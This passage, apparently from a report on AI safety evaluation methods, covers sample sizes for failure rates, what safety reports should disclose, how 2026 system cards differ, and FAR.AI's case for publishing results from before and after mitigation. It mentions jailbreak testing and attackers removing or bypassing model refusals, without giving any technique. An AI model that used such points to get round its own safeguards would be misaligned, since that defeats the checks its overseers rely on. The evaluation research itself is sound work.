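If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Distinguishing an unsafe failure rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5% then takes 915 prompts without a failure. The number rises to 9,204 for 0.1% against 0.05%, and to 92,097 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

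People will disagree about L, and a developer could choose a value that gives the answer they want. Fixing L before the test and showing the decision for a range of values makes this harder.

### What a report should contain

Public standards for this kind of report are still weak. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

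A report should first identify what the developer compared. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that one product name can cover changing weights, system prompts, filters, tools and routing. The report should therefore state the version, settings and date for both sides of the comparison, along with the source of the prompts and the unit of the failure rate.

The report should then give the number of failures and answers for each version, the number of prompts fixed and newly broken, an interval for the change, the clusters used to calculate that interval, and the judge's error rates on both versions. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the planned analyses, the reason for the chosen significance level, the smallest detectable effect, and the treatment of multiple comparisons and early stopping. The report should also disclose tests the developer ran but did not feature, since six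 significant results mean little unless readers know that 120 tests were run.

A report should give the severity of failures separately from their rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the spread of failure severity, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average. A mitigation that removes only mild failures would lower the failure rate without changing the worst cases.

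### System cards of 2026

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how the observations were correlated. Two cards from August and September 2026 show how much reporting practice still varies.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
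|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Earlier models, in some cases later versions than those first released | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Counts | More than 54,000 replayed coding tasks, with roughly half as many flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol | None for the automated safety tests, only differences in percentage points |
| Intervals | 95% intervals for each model's refusal rate on fixed jailbreaks | None for the safety differences |
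| Pairing and clusters | Not described for the fixed jailbreak tests, though half the prompts come from one held-out attacker | Not described |
| Judge checks | A warning that graders change, so older published scores are generally not comparable | A manual review of flagged answers |

Google DeepMind's manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is useful information about severity, but the review did not cover answers that the automated judge passed, and a fair comparison would need the same review of the older model's flagged answers.

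Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a regression more directly. It calls the safety results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5 and says that the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also says that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat product, improved the handling of such requests. Testing with and without these instructions separates a weakness in the model from the effect of the mitigation. For each evaluation, the card also states whether the model tested was Fable, which has extra safeguards, or Mythos.

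OpenAI tested Astra on challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the model and not the whole product. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because that setting covers most usage, and capability tests at the highest. Stating the setting is good practice, but Kaplan's results with reasoning on and off are a reason to test safety at the other settings too.

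### FAR.AI's case for publishing both results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, propose that companies test every frontier model both without and with its safety measures. The first test would usually measure what a version that refuses nothing could help an attacker do, and the second how often the released version complies with dangerous requests.

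Results from before and after mitigation can together support different decisions. A capable model that reliably refuses may be suitable for controlled access, but publishing its weights would be dangerous because attackers could remove the refusals. A model that complies but lacks dangerous knowledge may be safe for now, but a more capable successor could be dangerous if its safeguards are as weak. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found results from before and after mitigation for OpenAI's o1, only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5, and only results from a loosely defined "low-refusal" version for Claude 3 and 3.5.

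They also tested four models themselves. They had no access to unmitigated versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely triggered refusals. They then measured compliance on 39 open-ended dangerous questions. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous questions, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%.

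*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) compares each model's compliance rate to a 20% limit, which it calls arbitrary and purely illustrative. Five compliant answers out of 39 give a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 27%. The data therefore show that GPT-4o is above the limit, but not that the other three models are below it.

Bowen and colleagues argue that measuring both a model's dangerous knowledge and its refusal rate helps a company prepare for stronger models and for failed safeguards. This answers the objection that a company needs only one sound argument for safety, such as that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Their answer is persuasive for refusals, because attackers have repeatedly bypassed them.

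A second objection is that a version that refuses nothing would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security can manage this risk, and they would let companies give sensitive results confidentially to government institutes. Confidential reporting addresses the concern about publication better than the concern about theft, since the unrestricted version would still exist.

The proposed comparison may also fail to isolate the mitigation's effect. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, so no "before" model may exist until somebody builds one, and the two versions could then differ in more than the mitigation. Their minimum standard for public reports is a statement of whether a model crosses a capability threshold, which would not give readers the counts and intervals they need to check a claimed improvement.
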